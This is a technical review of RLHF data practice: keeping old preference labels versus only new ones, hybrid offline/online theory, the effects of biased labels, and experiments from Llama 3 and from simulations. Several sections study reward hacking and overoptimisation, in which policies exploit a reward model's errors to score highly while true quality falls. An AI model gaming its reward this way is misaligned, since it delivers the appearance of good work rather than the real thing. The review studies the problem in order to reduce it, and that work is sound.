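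Adding a pair to Σ never increases the uncertainty in any direction. By this measure, the only reason to drop old data is to save computing time, provided that one reward function generated all the labels.

### When old data make exploration unnecessary

In each round of the theoretical model, the developer estimates the reward from all the pairs so far, old and new, and finds the best policy under a KL penalty. The developer then takes m prompts, for each one samples a response from this policy and another from a second policy, and has people compare the two. After T rounds there are mT new labels.

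Xiong and colleagues give two ways to choose the second policy. If the old data have good coverage, the developer can use a fixed reference policy, usually the starting model. Otherwise the second policy has to explore by producing responses that differ from the first policy's in directions with high uncertainty, without moving too far from the first policy.

Let v* be the average difference in features between the best policy's responses and the reference policy's. The coverage condition is

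u_old(v*) ≤ C / (mT)^(1 − α)

where u_old is the uncertainty from the old pairs alone, C is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. If there are about as many old pairs as new ones, α is about 1/2. In that case, C is roughly 10 if one old pair in 100 differs along v*, and 100 if one in 10,000 does. Old data don't have to cover every kind of response to meet this condition, only the direction that separates the best policy from the reference.

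Under this condition, with the reference policy as the second policy and about d log d rounds or more, the policy π from at least one round satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≲ √(d/m) + c × u_all(v*) ≲ √(d/m) + c × C / (mT)^(1 − α)

Here J is a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, π* is the best policy, and u_all is the uncertainty from old and new pairs together. The symbol ≲ omits logarithms and constants that depend on the range of rewards. The first term shrinks as batches grow. The second term is the remaining uncertainty about v*, and its final form is pessimistic because it omits any coverage the new pairs add.

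When α is 1/2, the developer needs about (d² + dC²)/ε² new labels to come within ε of the best policy. With exploration and no old data, the developer needs about d²/ε². Both figures are upper bounds, so old data could still reduce the number of new labels needed, but the bounds don't show that they do. Old data help here by sparing the developer exploration, which is difficult because nobody has an exact formula for a neural network's uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) suggests that this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because following the current estimate can be efficient without deliberate exploration.

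Xiong and colleagues consider their assumption about the amount of old data realistic because Meta had about as many public pairs as new ones for Llama 2. But the similar sizes determine only α. C could be 10 or 1,000, depending on what the forum answers and summaries contain, and nobody has measured that. Xiong and colleagues also describe Meta's sampling from two model variants as a practical form of exploration. Llama 2 therefore used both of their remedies, old data and exploration, though either could have been enough in their theory.

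### Experiments that kept the old pairs

Xiong and colleagues tested the hybrid approach on a 3-billion-parameter model with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They trained the policies with DPO and used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model both to label responses and to score them. One run trained on 77,000 offline pairs. The hybrid run matched that total with 25,000 of those pairs and 52,000 new ones collected over three rounds.

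The hybrid policy reached a gold score of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for the offline policy. On prompts from a different dataset, the scores were 2.46 and 1.71. GPT-4 preferred the hybrid policy on 42 of 100 prompts and the offline policy on 13, with 45 ties. Replacing two thirds of the old pairs with newer ones helped, much as it had in Anthropic's equal-size comparison.

A third method did almost as well, with a gold score of 2.59, and used no new gold labels. It trained a reward model on the offline pairs and used that model to label the policy's own responses in several steps. Most of the hybrid run's advantage over offline DPO may therefore have come from training on fresh responses, which a reward model trained on old data could label fairly well.

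In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Xiong and colleagues mixed all the earlier pairs into every round. The policy's win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose in all three rounds and passed an offline DPO model's in the second. The final win rate was 30.5%, or 24.2% after correcting for length, so longer answers explain some of the improvement.

None of these experiments included a run that trained only on the newest pairs, so they don't show whether the old ones were still useful. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, the same gold model labelled the old and new pairs, so all the labels were based on one reward function. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about public data whose labels follow different standards.

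### When old labels are biased

It is reasonable to assume that all the labels reflect one reward function if the same labellers judge every round by the same instructions. The assumption is much less plausible for Llama 2's public data, where forum users and other companies' labellers judged the responses. If these groups prefer different things, adding old labels can make the reward estimate less accurate even as its uncertainty falls.

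The following illustration uses invented numbers. A developer wants to estimate one quantity, such as how much extra reward people give for a more detailed answer. Each label is a noisy measurement of it with a variance of 1. There are 10,000 old labels, which are 0.1 too high on average because forum users like detail more than the developer's labellers do. The n new labels are unbiased. If the developer gives the old average a weight of w and the new average a weight of 1 − w, the mean squared error is

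error = w² (0.1² + 1/10,000) + (1 − w)² / n

and the best weight is w = (1/n) / (1/n + 0.0101).

| New labels | Error with new labels only | Error with simple pooling | Best weight on old average | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 50% | 0.0050 |
| 2,500 | 0.0004 | 0.0065 | 4% | 0.00038 |

With 100 new labels, giving the old labels half the weight halves the error compared with using the new labels alone. Simple pooling, which counts every label equally, does not increase the error. With 2,500 new labels, simple pooling gives the old labels 80% of the weight and has about 16 times the error of the new labels alone. Even at the best weight, the old labels reduce the error by only 4%.

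In this example, an old label should count for about a hundredth of a new one, however many new ones there are. The 10,000 old labels are worth about 99 new ones, and adding more old labels with the same bias would never raise that above 100. The same public dataset could therefore help a project in its first weeks and harm it later.

The uncertainty measure u doesn't reflect this harm. With λ left out, pooling the old data with the 2,500 new labels lowers u from 0.020 to 0.009, while the typical error rises from 0.02 to 0.08. In *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), which models general reinforcement learning, the value of old data depends both on their coverage and on how much the environment has changed since they were collected. A change in what labellers reward could have a similar effect in RLHF.

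The effect of bias can be reduced in more ways in a real reward model than in a single average. Forum answers and assistant replies look different, so a large model may learn to score them by somewhat different standards. Bias also matters most where old and new pairs cover the same differences. In the readability example, old labels that were off by 0.1 would still be far better than none, because the new pairs contained no information about readability. It would make sense to keep old pairs that cover differences the new ones leave out and to give less weight to the rest. Developers don't know the bias in advance, but they can try several proportions of old data and measure accuracy on new labels held out of training.

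### Reward hacking from a single unlucky label

Even unbiased labels can mislead a policy if there are too few of them. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) attributes some reward hacking to partial coverage, where a dataset compares some responses often and others rarely. If one response is worth one point more than another and the dataset compares them only once, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 27% chance that the label is wrong. A wrong label may lead training to push the policy towards the worse response.

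Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking. In Type II, a good response appears in few comparisons and looks bad by chance, so training makes the policy less likely to produce it.

They proved that both can happen in examples with only three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, the data cover the best response well and a bad one poorly. With at least about 10% probability, DPO and three related methods produce a policy whose average reward is more than 0.15 below the best available. In the Type II example, the starting policy is already the best available, and training lowers its average reward by more than 0.1, again with at least about 10% probability.

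For DPO, both results hold at any strength of the KL penalty. The penalty does not depend on how many comparisons support a preference. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that reward hacking can occur even when the policy has moved only slightly from the reference policy.

This is the best theoretical support for Meta's guess that public pairs prevent reward hacking. If a dataset compared the same two responses nine times instead of once, the majority would favour the worse one only about 7% of the time. Old pairs could supply the extra comparisons, provided their labels follow the same standard.

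But a broad public dataset can introduce many kinds of response that appear in only one or two pairs. One unlucky label can be worse than none, because without it the policy might have kept that response near its original probability. The danger is probably smaller in a neural network than in the three-response examples, since the network also learns from similar pairs. Still, old data are most likely to limit this kind of reward hacking if they add comparisons where existing ones are scarce, which even a large dataset may not do.

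Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER, needs no extra data. It trains the policy against an unfavourable reward function that still fits the labels. The resulting policy is guaranteed to perform close to the best policy the data cover, with a gap that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of preference pairs. POWER solves the Type I example but not the Type II one, so they also update the labels during training, which gradually stops pairs with little support from affecting the policy.

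They tested the combined method on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. With about 7,000 existing pairs from HelpSteer2, its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 31.5%, compared with 18.5% for DPO. When the pairs came from the initial model's own responses, the rates were 47.2% and 40.9%. The larger gain on existing pairs fits their account, since such pairs should leave more gaps in coverage, although the two tests also used different initial models. In a second set of tests, with a larger dataset, the gains were nearly equal at 4.5 points on existing pairs and 4.8 on the model's own responses. These benchmarks measure answer quality, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

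### Fewer new labels, or only the newest ones

The 2023 hybrid theorem did not establish whether old data reduce the number of new labels needed. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) called its coverage assumption impractical and criticised the theorem for not comparing hybrid learning with purely offline or purely online learning. In their method, the developer keeps every new pair and adds a random sample of old pairs at each update. Too small a sample wastes information, while too large a sample keeps the policy too close to the behaviour in the old data and may hinder exploration. They recommend a sample size proportional to T, the total number of new labels.

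With linear rewards, their method then satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≲ √(d × d_hyb / T)

where d_hyb is the number of directions that the old data cover poorly. With new labels alone, no method can guarantee an error below about √(d²/T) on every problem. Suppose there are 100 directions and the old data cover 75 of them well, so that d_hyb is 25. The bound is then half as large for the same number of new labels, or equally large with a quarter of them.

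The saving may be smaller in practice, because the bound for the hybrid method leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. But the result still gives a reason to keep data from weak models. The old pairs don't have to contain responses similar to the best policy's, because comparisons between two poor responses can also show which features people value.

Bose and colleagues tested the method only in a small simulation with 500 possible responses, 100 features and no language model. Offline methods did poorly on the 500 old pairs alone. Training on those pairs plus new ones produced a better policy than purely online methods did with the same total number of pairs. As in the earlier experiment, a single reward function generated every label.

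A newer analysis, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), supports using only the latest pairs. Kim and colleagues studied a version of DPO that trains in each round on the newest batch alone. If the batch is large enough, the policy moves closer to the best one. Its responses then cover the best policy's responses better, which makes the next batch more informative. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each round. A learner with only pairs from the starting policy improves much more slowly, and in the worst case needs four times as many pairs to halve its error. In their experiments with language models, on-policy DPO beat the offline version and kept improving from round to round.

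The proof assumes that the best policy's own responses vary in every direction. That assumption doesn't hold in the readability example, where training only on new pairs was dangerous because new summaries never differed in readability and so newer batches could not cover it. If the policy still wrote a garbled summary now and then, a large enough batch would include some, and the old pairs would matter less. The choice between using all the data and using only the newest batch therefore depends partly on how varied the policy's responses remain, and RLHF tends to reduce that variety.

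Kim and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't need this assumption. Before training begins, the developer chooses pairs of responses that cover all the directions well, then mixes them with on-policy pairs. In their model, convergence is then guaranteed in two rounds, regardless of the starting policy's coverage. The added pairs are a kind of offline data, but unlike the pairs in a public dataset such as StackExchange, they are chosen for coverage and the developer can have its own labellers judge them.

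## A four-round simulation: newest labels against all labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi directly compared using only the newest batch of preference pairs with using all batches. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of human labellers, tried different rules for combining the pairs from each round, and measured how good the resulting policies were. Neither Meta nor Anthropic published such a comparison.

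### A thousand labels a round

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter policy on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF, and trained reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. The gold reward model, which served as the simulated judge, had 7 billion. Much of this setup came from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which explains the difference in size. A real reward model can't fully capture human preferences, so the simulated judge should also be too complex for the small reward models to copy.

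Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one.
2. The team trained a fresh reward model for five passes over the preference pairs.
3. They reset the policy to its fine-tuned state and trained it against the new reward model for 6,000 PPO steps.

The simulation used a KL penalty coefficient, β, of 0.0001. At a KL divergence of 200, the penalty deducted only 0.02 points, so it did little to prevent the policy from overoptimising. Every 300 steps, the gold model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions.

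The three data rules differ in what the reward model trains on. By the fourth round, the team had pairs from the fine-tuned starting model and from the policies of rounds one to three.

| Rule | Pairs in round four | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | The round-three policy |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | 1,000 from each of the four policies |
| Constant-size sample | 1,000 | About 250 from each of the four policies |

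The team ran most settings with eight random seeds, but had enough computing power for only four with the newest round alone.

### Pooling gave the best policies

In the first round, the policy's gold score fell steeply and became negative once its KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies trained under all three rules kept positive gold scores at that KL divergence. So the newest labels alone were enough to prevent the collapse.

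Pooling all labels gave the highest gold scores, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. The constant-size sample came next, only slightly ahead of the newest round alone. The rules were already in this order by the second round.

Some developers stop training before a policy has moved that far, as OpenAI did with its summarisation policy. Divergences are only roughly comparable between models, but a developer that stops this early might see little of the advantage that Wolf and colleagues measured.

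Pooling didn't eliminate overoptimisation. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed over the rounds, but some of it remained after the fourth, and most methods improved little after the third.

The team also compared the distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. With pooled labels, the two distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergence in every round. With only the newest round's labels, they stayed close in the fourth round. The policies' gold scores are better evidence on whether to drop old data, because the distribution comparison ignores which response received which score. A reward model could match the gold distribution perfectly while giving the right set of scores to the wrong responses.

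### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured how gold scores rise and fall within one round. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the judge and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. Under PPO, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL

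R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, KL is the policy's divergence from that starting policy, and α and β are constants the team fitted to each reward model's results. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n sampling, the curve was d(α − βd).

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 20 and returns to its starting value at 148. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.35, the peak is a quarter higher and occurs at a divergence of 41. In the PPO experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α, so the policy improved for longer before it declined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, so these methods have the same problem even though they don't use a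 separate reward model.

More preference pairs also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend on their training settings, but it suggests a developer can't make up for missing labels with a stronger penalty.

They also worked out what repeated rounds should achieve. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each and the same α and β throughout, its final gold score is

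R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from repetition is βd log k, so the second round provides half of the gain from four rounds, the third 29% and the fourth 21%. The diminishing gains in the four-round simulation resemble this, but the formula doesn't strictly apply there because the policy restarted from the same point each round instead of continuing from where it had stopped.

### More labels or more varied ones

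With pooling, the fourth reward model trains on four times as many pairs as it would from the newest round alone, and those pairs come from four policies instead of one.

The constant-size sample helps separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of covering more policies. It contains responses from all four policies but the same number of pairs as the newest round, and it did only slightly better than that round alone. The full pool has four times as many pairs from the same four policies, and moving to it produced the larger improvement. Most of pooling's advantage therefore probably came from having more labels.

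The single-round experiments support this, because all their pairs came from one policy and adding more still helped. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the number of training steps could explain the benefit. Reward models trained for one pass over 2,000 pairs had a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, barely better than the 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes over the same pairs lowered the loss only to 0.684 and didn't change the gold score. One pass over 8,000 pairs lowered it to 0.655 and gave much better gold scores. The pooled reward model in the four-round simulation also took four times as many training steps as the others, but longer training alone probably wouldn't have produced its lead.

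But those figures also suggest that the simulation exaggerates what a large developer would gain. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved steadily above that. With 1,000 labels a round, pooling took the reward model from below that threshold to twice it. The threshold can't have been exactly the same in the two setups, because the first-round policy reached positive gold scores before it collapsed. Still, additional labels were probably unusually valuable in the simulation. Meta's last weekly batch alone was about 250 times as large as one of the simulation's rounds, and with that many new labels, a developer has less need of old ones to enlarge the training set.

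Variety may also help more than the constant-size sample's small advantage suggests. That sample replaces about 750 of the newest pairs, which best match the responses the reward model is about to score, with older ones. The small net gain could therefore be a sizeable benefit from variety, mostly offset by the loss of fresh pairs. Pooling adds the older pairs without removing any of the newest. With only four seeds for the newest round, though, it is uncertain whether the constant-size sample has an advantage at all.

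A fourth rule that used 4,000 pairs, all from the round-three policy, would have shown more clearly whether old labels are worth as much as new ones or are useful but worth less. Anthropic's equal-size experiment, in which a mixture of phases beat the oldest phase alone, doesn't answer this either. A developer who already has old labels can still use the simulation's result, because the choice is between adding them and leaving them out. But a developer deciding how many new labels to buy would need to know how old and new labels compare.

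The variety in the simulation was also limited to responses. Each round used the same instructions, so pooling gave the reward model four pairs per instruction but no new subjects. If the constant-size sample draws 250 pairs at random from each round, it covers only about 680 of the 1,000 instructions. The team therefore tried a version that included every instruction exactly once, which did slightly better between 100 and 250 nats. This test provides little evidence about the value of public datasets, which would add prompts on quite different subjects.

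### Keeping old reward models instead of old labels

Pooling requires more computing as rounds accumulate. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 10,000 pairs in total, compared with 4,000 under the other two rules. To use earlier rounds with less computing, Wolf and colleagues tried keeping the reward model from each round and combining them. They tested averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters into one model.

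With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters didn't clearly improve on using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score brought the policy close to the pooled result by the fourth round. This makes sense because the four reward models, each trained on a separate round, together learned from all 4,000 labels. A developer who has lost the old labels but kept the old reward models may be able to recover some of the labels' value. But scoring each response then takes four models instead of one, during the most compute-intensive part of training.

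However, combining reward models doesn't reliably help. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), training with an ensemble of reward models from different model families produced responses that judges rated worse than those of a policy trained without this countermeasure.

The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference. Resetting it to its fine-tuned state was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, with a constant-size sample for the reward model, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same data rule and a reset, the score improved every round. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

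The formula for repeated rounds assumes that the policy takes a short step, gets a new reward model and continues training from there. But in the simulation, each step was long enough for the policy to exploit its reward model, and continuing from that policy preserved the damage. Better preference data, old or new, may not help a developer who keeps training such a policy.

### One judge and correct labels

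The simulation's main limitation for Meta's case is that one gold model labelled every pair, as in the hybrid-learning experiments, so old labels could not conflict with new ones. The result supports keeping labels from one's own earlier rounds when labelling standards have stayed the same, but it is not evidence for mixing in StackExchange data.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of chat models in production, provides some evidence from a real labelling operation. Its developers retrained their reward models as new batches of labels arrived. Accuracy rose on each new batch, and they saw no forgetting of earlier batches and no conflict between batches. They credited this to keeping their annotation guidelines nearly constant. Newer batches did little to improve accuracy on older ones, which suggests that each batch contained information the others lacked.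 That is a reason to keep old batches if the policy still produces the kinds of response they cover. A comparison with reward models trained on the newest batch alone would have shown how much accuracy is lost without the old batches.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* comes closer to a comparison of old, new and mixed pairs. With only the first iteration's pairs, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 lower on ArenaHard, two benchmarks of answer quality, while the reward model's accuracy hardly changed. With only the pairs that compare newer policies, the policy lost less and the reward model's accuracy fell slightly. In this experiment, then, new pairs mattered more for the policy, and old pairs mainly preserved the reward model's general accuracy. The old pairs may have helped little because the base reward model had labeled them itself. In the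 four-round simulation, the judge supplied every old label, so those labels contained information that a new reward model lacked.

Theoretical accounts of RLHF with repeated labelling usually assume that old and new labels are pooled. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each new pair joins a growing dataset and the reward model trains on all of it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, instead trained a small reward model on a buffer of 50 recent samples, with five new ones at each iteration. The policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away, even though every label was correct. By exploiting the reward model's errors, the policy also determined the next version's training data, and retraining could reinforce the errors.

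Gauthier and colleagues found the collapse particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent what the judge valued, and a larger one substantially reduced the problem. The short memory may therefore not fully explain the collapse. Larger reward models also did better in the four-round simulation, so some of the overoptimisation that remained after pooling may have come from the models' small size. A developer with a reward model a hundred times larger might see less overoptimisation and less benefit from old pairs.

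Repeating the four-round comparison at that scale would be expensive, since it requires full policy training under each rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, did not rerun the data rules, but their method could provide a cheaper first check. They predict how a change to the reward model will affect a policy from samples of the current policy's responses:

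change in a feature ≈ κ × covariance(feature, change in reward)

The feature can be anything measurable about a response, such as its length, and κ is a constant fitted to earlier runs. The covariance is computed among responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. The formula also works when the feature is how much the reward model overrates a response compared with a trusted judge. To check old data, a developer could train one reward model with the old pairs and another without them, then score the same responses with both. If adding the old pairs raises scores most for responses that the current reward model already overrates, reward hacking should increase.

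In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, this covariance ranked reward-model changes almost correctly by their effect on overrating during the first 30 training steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed for changes the team had deliberately planted, though it held for three real upgrades. A favourable forecast would therefore justify a longer training run with the old pairs, but couldn't replace it.

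## Llama 3 and later experiments: favouring the newest labels

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference pairs it had collected so far, but trained the policy mainly on the latest batches. It trained the policy with DPO, which uses the pairs directly. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

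### Meta's rules for each stage

In each round, annotators held conversations with Meta's models. At every turn they compared two responses from different models and rated how strongly they preferred one. Sometimes they edited the chosen response, which gave three ranked responses. Meta trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses generated by the latest policy for each prompt. It then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the selected responses and other data, and trained that model further with DPO.

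Meta limited DPO to recent batches of preference data because the responses in them were closer to those of the policy being trained. It took the latest batches for each capability, so a large new batch of general conversations presumably didn't displace the most recent coding pairs.

Meta mostly stopped training the policy on old preference pairs, but the old labels still influenced it indirectly because they helped train the reward model that selected responses for fine-tuning.

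At both stages, Meta used only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". With Llama 2, annotators had found more responses nearly equal as the policy improved. If the same happened with Llama 3, this filter would have removed a larger fraction of the new pairs than of the old ones, increasing the old pairs' share of the reward model's data. Meta made the prompts more complex as the model improved, which may have limited this effect.

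Meta seems to have stopped using public preference data between Llama 2 and Llama 3. About 1.5 million public pairs were available for Llama 2's reward models, but the Llama 3 report gives statistics only for pairs Meta collected itself and names no public dataset for reward modelling. The report doesn't explain the change. Meta may have had enough labels of its own. It also removed the margin term from the reward model's loss because the term helped less after Meta scaled up its data, and forum answers may also have become less helpful for the same reason.

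Meta did not publish a comparison of reward models trained with and without public pairs, or of policies trained with DPO on all batches and on only recent ones. Its choices are useful evidence of what an experienced developer preferred, but don't show how much they affected accuracy or quality.

### Why old pairs cost DPO more

Suppose an early model wrote two summaries of the broken-fridge post, one garbled and one readable but missing how long the fridge was broken. A labeller picks the readable one. That judgement is still correct years later, and a reward model can learn from it that readability matters. But the current policy already writes readable summaries that include that detail. DPO on this pair would make a mediocre summary more likely relative to a garbled one, when the policy is unlikely to write either.

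DPO also gives easy pairs more influence than reward-model training does. Once a reward model ranks a pair correctly by a gap of 4, the pair has almost no effect on training. DPO measures its gap relative to the starting model, so the gap is zero at first even if that model already assigns the readable summary a much higher probability. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used, training keeps strengthening a distinction the starting model already made until the policy has widened the difference in log-probability by another 40, which brings the gap to 4.

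Meta had another reason to avoid weak old responses. It added the ordinary next-token loss on chosen responses to DPO, with a weight of 0.2, to stabilise training and stop the probability of those responses from falling. This term trains the policy to imitate the chosen response even if it is poor by current standards. In early rounds, Meta found excessive emojis and exclamation marks in its training data, and it also had to limit overused apologies. A later policy could have learned these patterns from old pairs that contained them.

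Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed a single DPO update. To a first approximation, the change in a response's log-probability is proportional to how often the response appears in the pairs, multiplied by

true chance of winning − chance of winning implied by the current policy

Both chances are averages over the responses that a given response competes with. In this analysis, a good response that never appears in the data gets no update, so training on pairs from a weak model can leave the probabilities of a stronger policy's best responses unchanged. In practice, when Kim and colleagues trained a model on one pair, it also became more likely to write a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. Old pairs can therefore still affect new responses, but less directly than pairs that contain them.

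### Costs to the reward model

Weak old responses are less of a problem for a reward model, but changes in labelling standards can still harm it, as in the earlier example of biased labels. Meta regularly reviewed the quality of its Llama 3 labels and gave annotators feedback, which should have improved later labels but may also have made them less consistent with earlier ones.

Large numbers of easy pairs are another problem. It takes about 28 pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a gap of 4 to have as much influence as one pair whose responses it can't yet tell apart. Early in training, though, the model hasn't learned the easy pairs either, so they count as much as the hard ones. If it trains for only one pass, many easy pairs can take up much of that pass.

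Old data can also take up reward model capacity with subjects the developer no longer cares about. About 82% of Meta's comparisons for Llama 3 were general English conversations, 7% were about coding, 5% were in other languages and 6% involved reasoning and tools. Reddit summaries would have been a poor match for most of these. This is probably the smallest drawback of old data for a developer with large reward models, since Anthropic's larger models learned from conflicting sources with little loss of accuracy.

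In the four-round simulation, training the reward model on the newest round alone gave worse policies than pooling the rounds, so these drawbacks don't mean that older rounds should be dropped.

### When other models' responses teach more

Even for DPO, a policy's own responses are not always the best training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models in two iterations, with either offline or on-policy pairs for each iteration. The offline pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pairs.

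The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in per cent. The two approximate figures follow from gains and ratios the team reported.

| First iteration | Second iteration | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Offline | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Offline | Offline | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
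| Offline | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Offline | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 gained much more from its own responses than from offline pairs in every comparison. Zephyr gained more from offline pairs at first, but after one iteration on them, it gained over four times as much from its own responses as from more offline pairs. Phi-2 always did better with offline pairs, but its scores changed by less than two points, so some of the differences may be noise.

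Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, a model needs varied responses to learn what people prefer in general. In the second, it needs good responses, and its own may be better than those in the public dataset. The models' starting points fit this explanation, since Meta had already trained its Instruct model on preferences, whereas the Zephyr model had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

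The team proposed a separate way to measure a model's stage, because identifying it only by which data worked better would make the explanation circular. They compare the offline responses with the policy's own to see which are closer to the distribution the labelling model favours. The practical advice is to use public pairs first and newer ones later. Anthropic trained its 2022 reward models in the same order, though Sun's results concern policies, not reward models.

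### Mixing the two in one training run

In a related experiment, *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) combined offline and on-policy pairs in a single DPO run instead of using them one after the other. The total number of pairs was kept constant, so the mixture had no advantage in size. The on-policy pairs came from the model before DPO, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model judged which response was better.

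These are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent:

| Starting model | Dataset | Before DPO | Offline only | On-policy only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

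The mixture scored highest in every comparison. Li and Khashabi report an average improvement of 6.03 points over the two single sources, but that figure matches the Tulu results alone. The same calculation for the Llama model gives 3.0 points. The mixture also had the highest average across eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, usually by about a point or less.

On-policy and offline pairs were better at different tasks. With the Llama model, on-policy pairs gave a higher win rate than offline pairs did, by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding. Offline pairs were ahead by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so the policy can learn by comparing its own correct and incorrect attempts. For a request to describe an imaginary city, other models may offer approaches that the policy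 would rarely try.

Li and Khashabi then varied the proportions and found that an equal mix worked best. The result is specific to these models and datasets, so a developer with a million new labels shouldn't assume it needs a million old ones.

Variety alone didn't explain the mixture's benefit. Two ways of making the Llama model's own responses more varied both gave lower win rates than the mixture's 29.4%. Prompting for different answers gave 21.4%, which was lower than before DPO. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, gave 26.9%, 26.8% and 26.2% at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The labelling model also scored these varied responses much lower than the responses in the mixture.

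The quality of the offline pairs mattered more than how closely they resembled the policy's own responses. When the team trained on selected fractions of UltraFeedback, choosing the pairs with the highest total reward usually beat choosing the pairs the model was most likely to write. It also beat choosing pairs with a large difference in quality or in content, except when the team kept half of the dataset. Mixing the best 40% of the offline pairs with an equal number of on-policy pairs worked better than the unfiltered mixture.

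This is better evidence for keeping good outside data than for keeping data from a developer's own earlier rounds. UltraFeedback includes responses from GPT-4, which was stronger than the 8-billion-parameter models in the experiment, whereas Meta's first Llama 3 batches came from weaker versions of the policy it was training. The filtering result suggests that a developer should choose among old pairs by the quality of their responses rather than by date alone.

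The two studies differ on how much on-policy data help. Sun's team found that such data gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a clear advantage, at 34.0% against 27.7%. Li and Khashabi found almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with prompts from the same dataset. The studies used different labelling models and training settings, and Li and Khashabi acknowledge that their settings may not have been the best. The value of fresh pairs may therefore depend as much on the labeller as on the source of the responses. Both studies also relied heavily on a benchmark judged by a language model, and neither tested reward hacking directly.

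### Giving old labels less weight

Instead of keeping or dropping each old pair, a developer can change how much it counts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes retraining the reward model partway through policy training on the same labels, but with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce:

weight = π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected) / ( π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected) )

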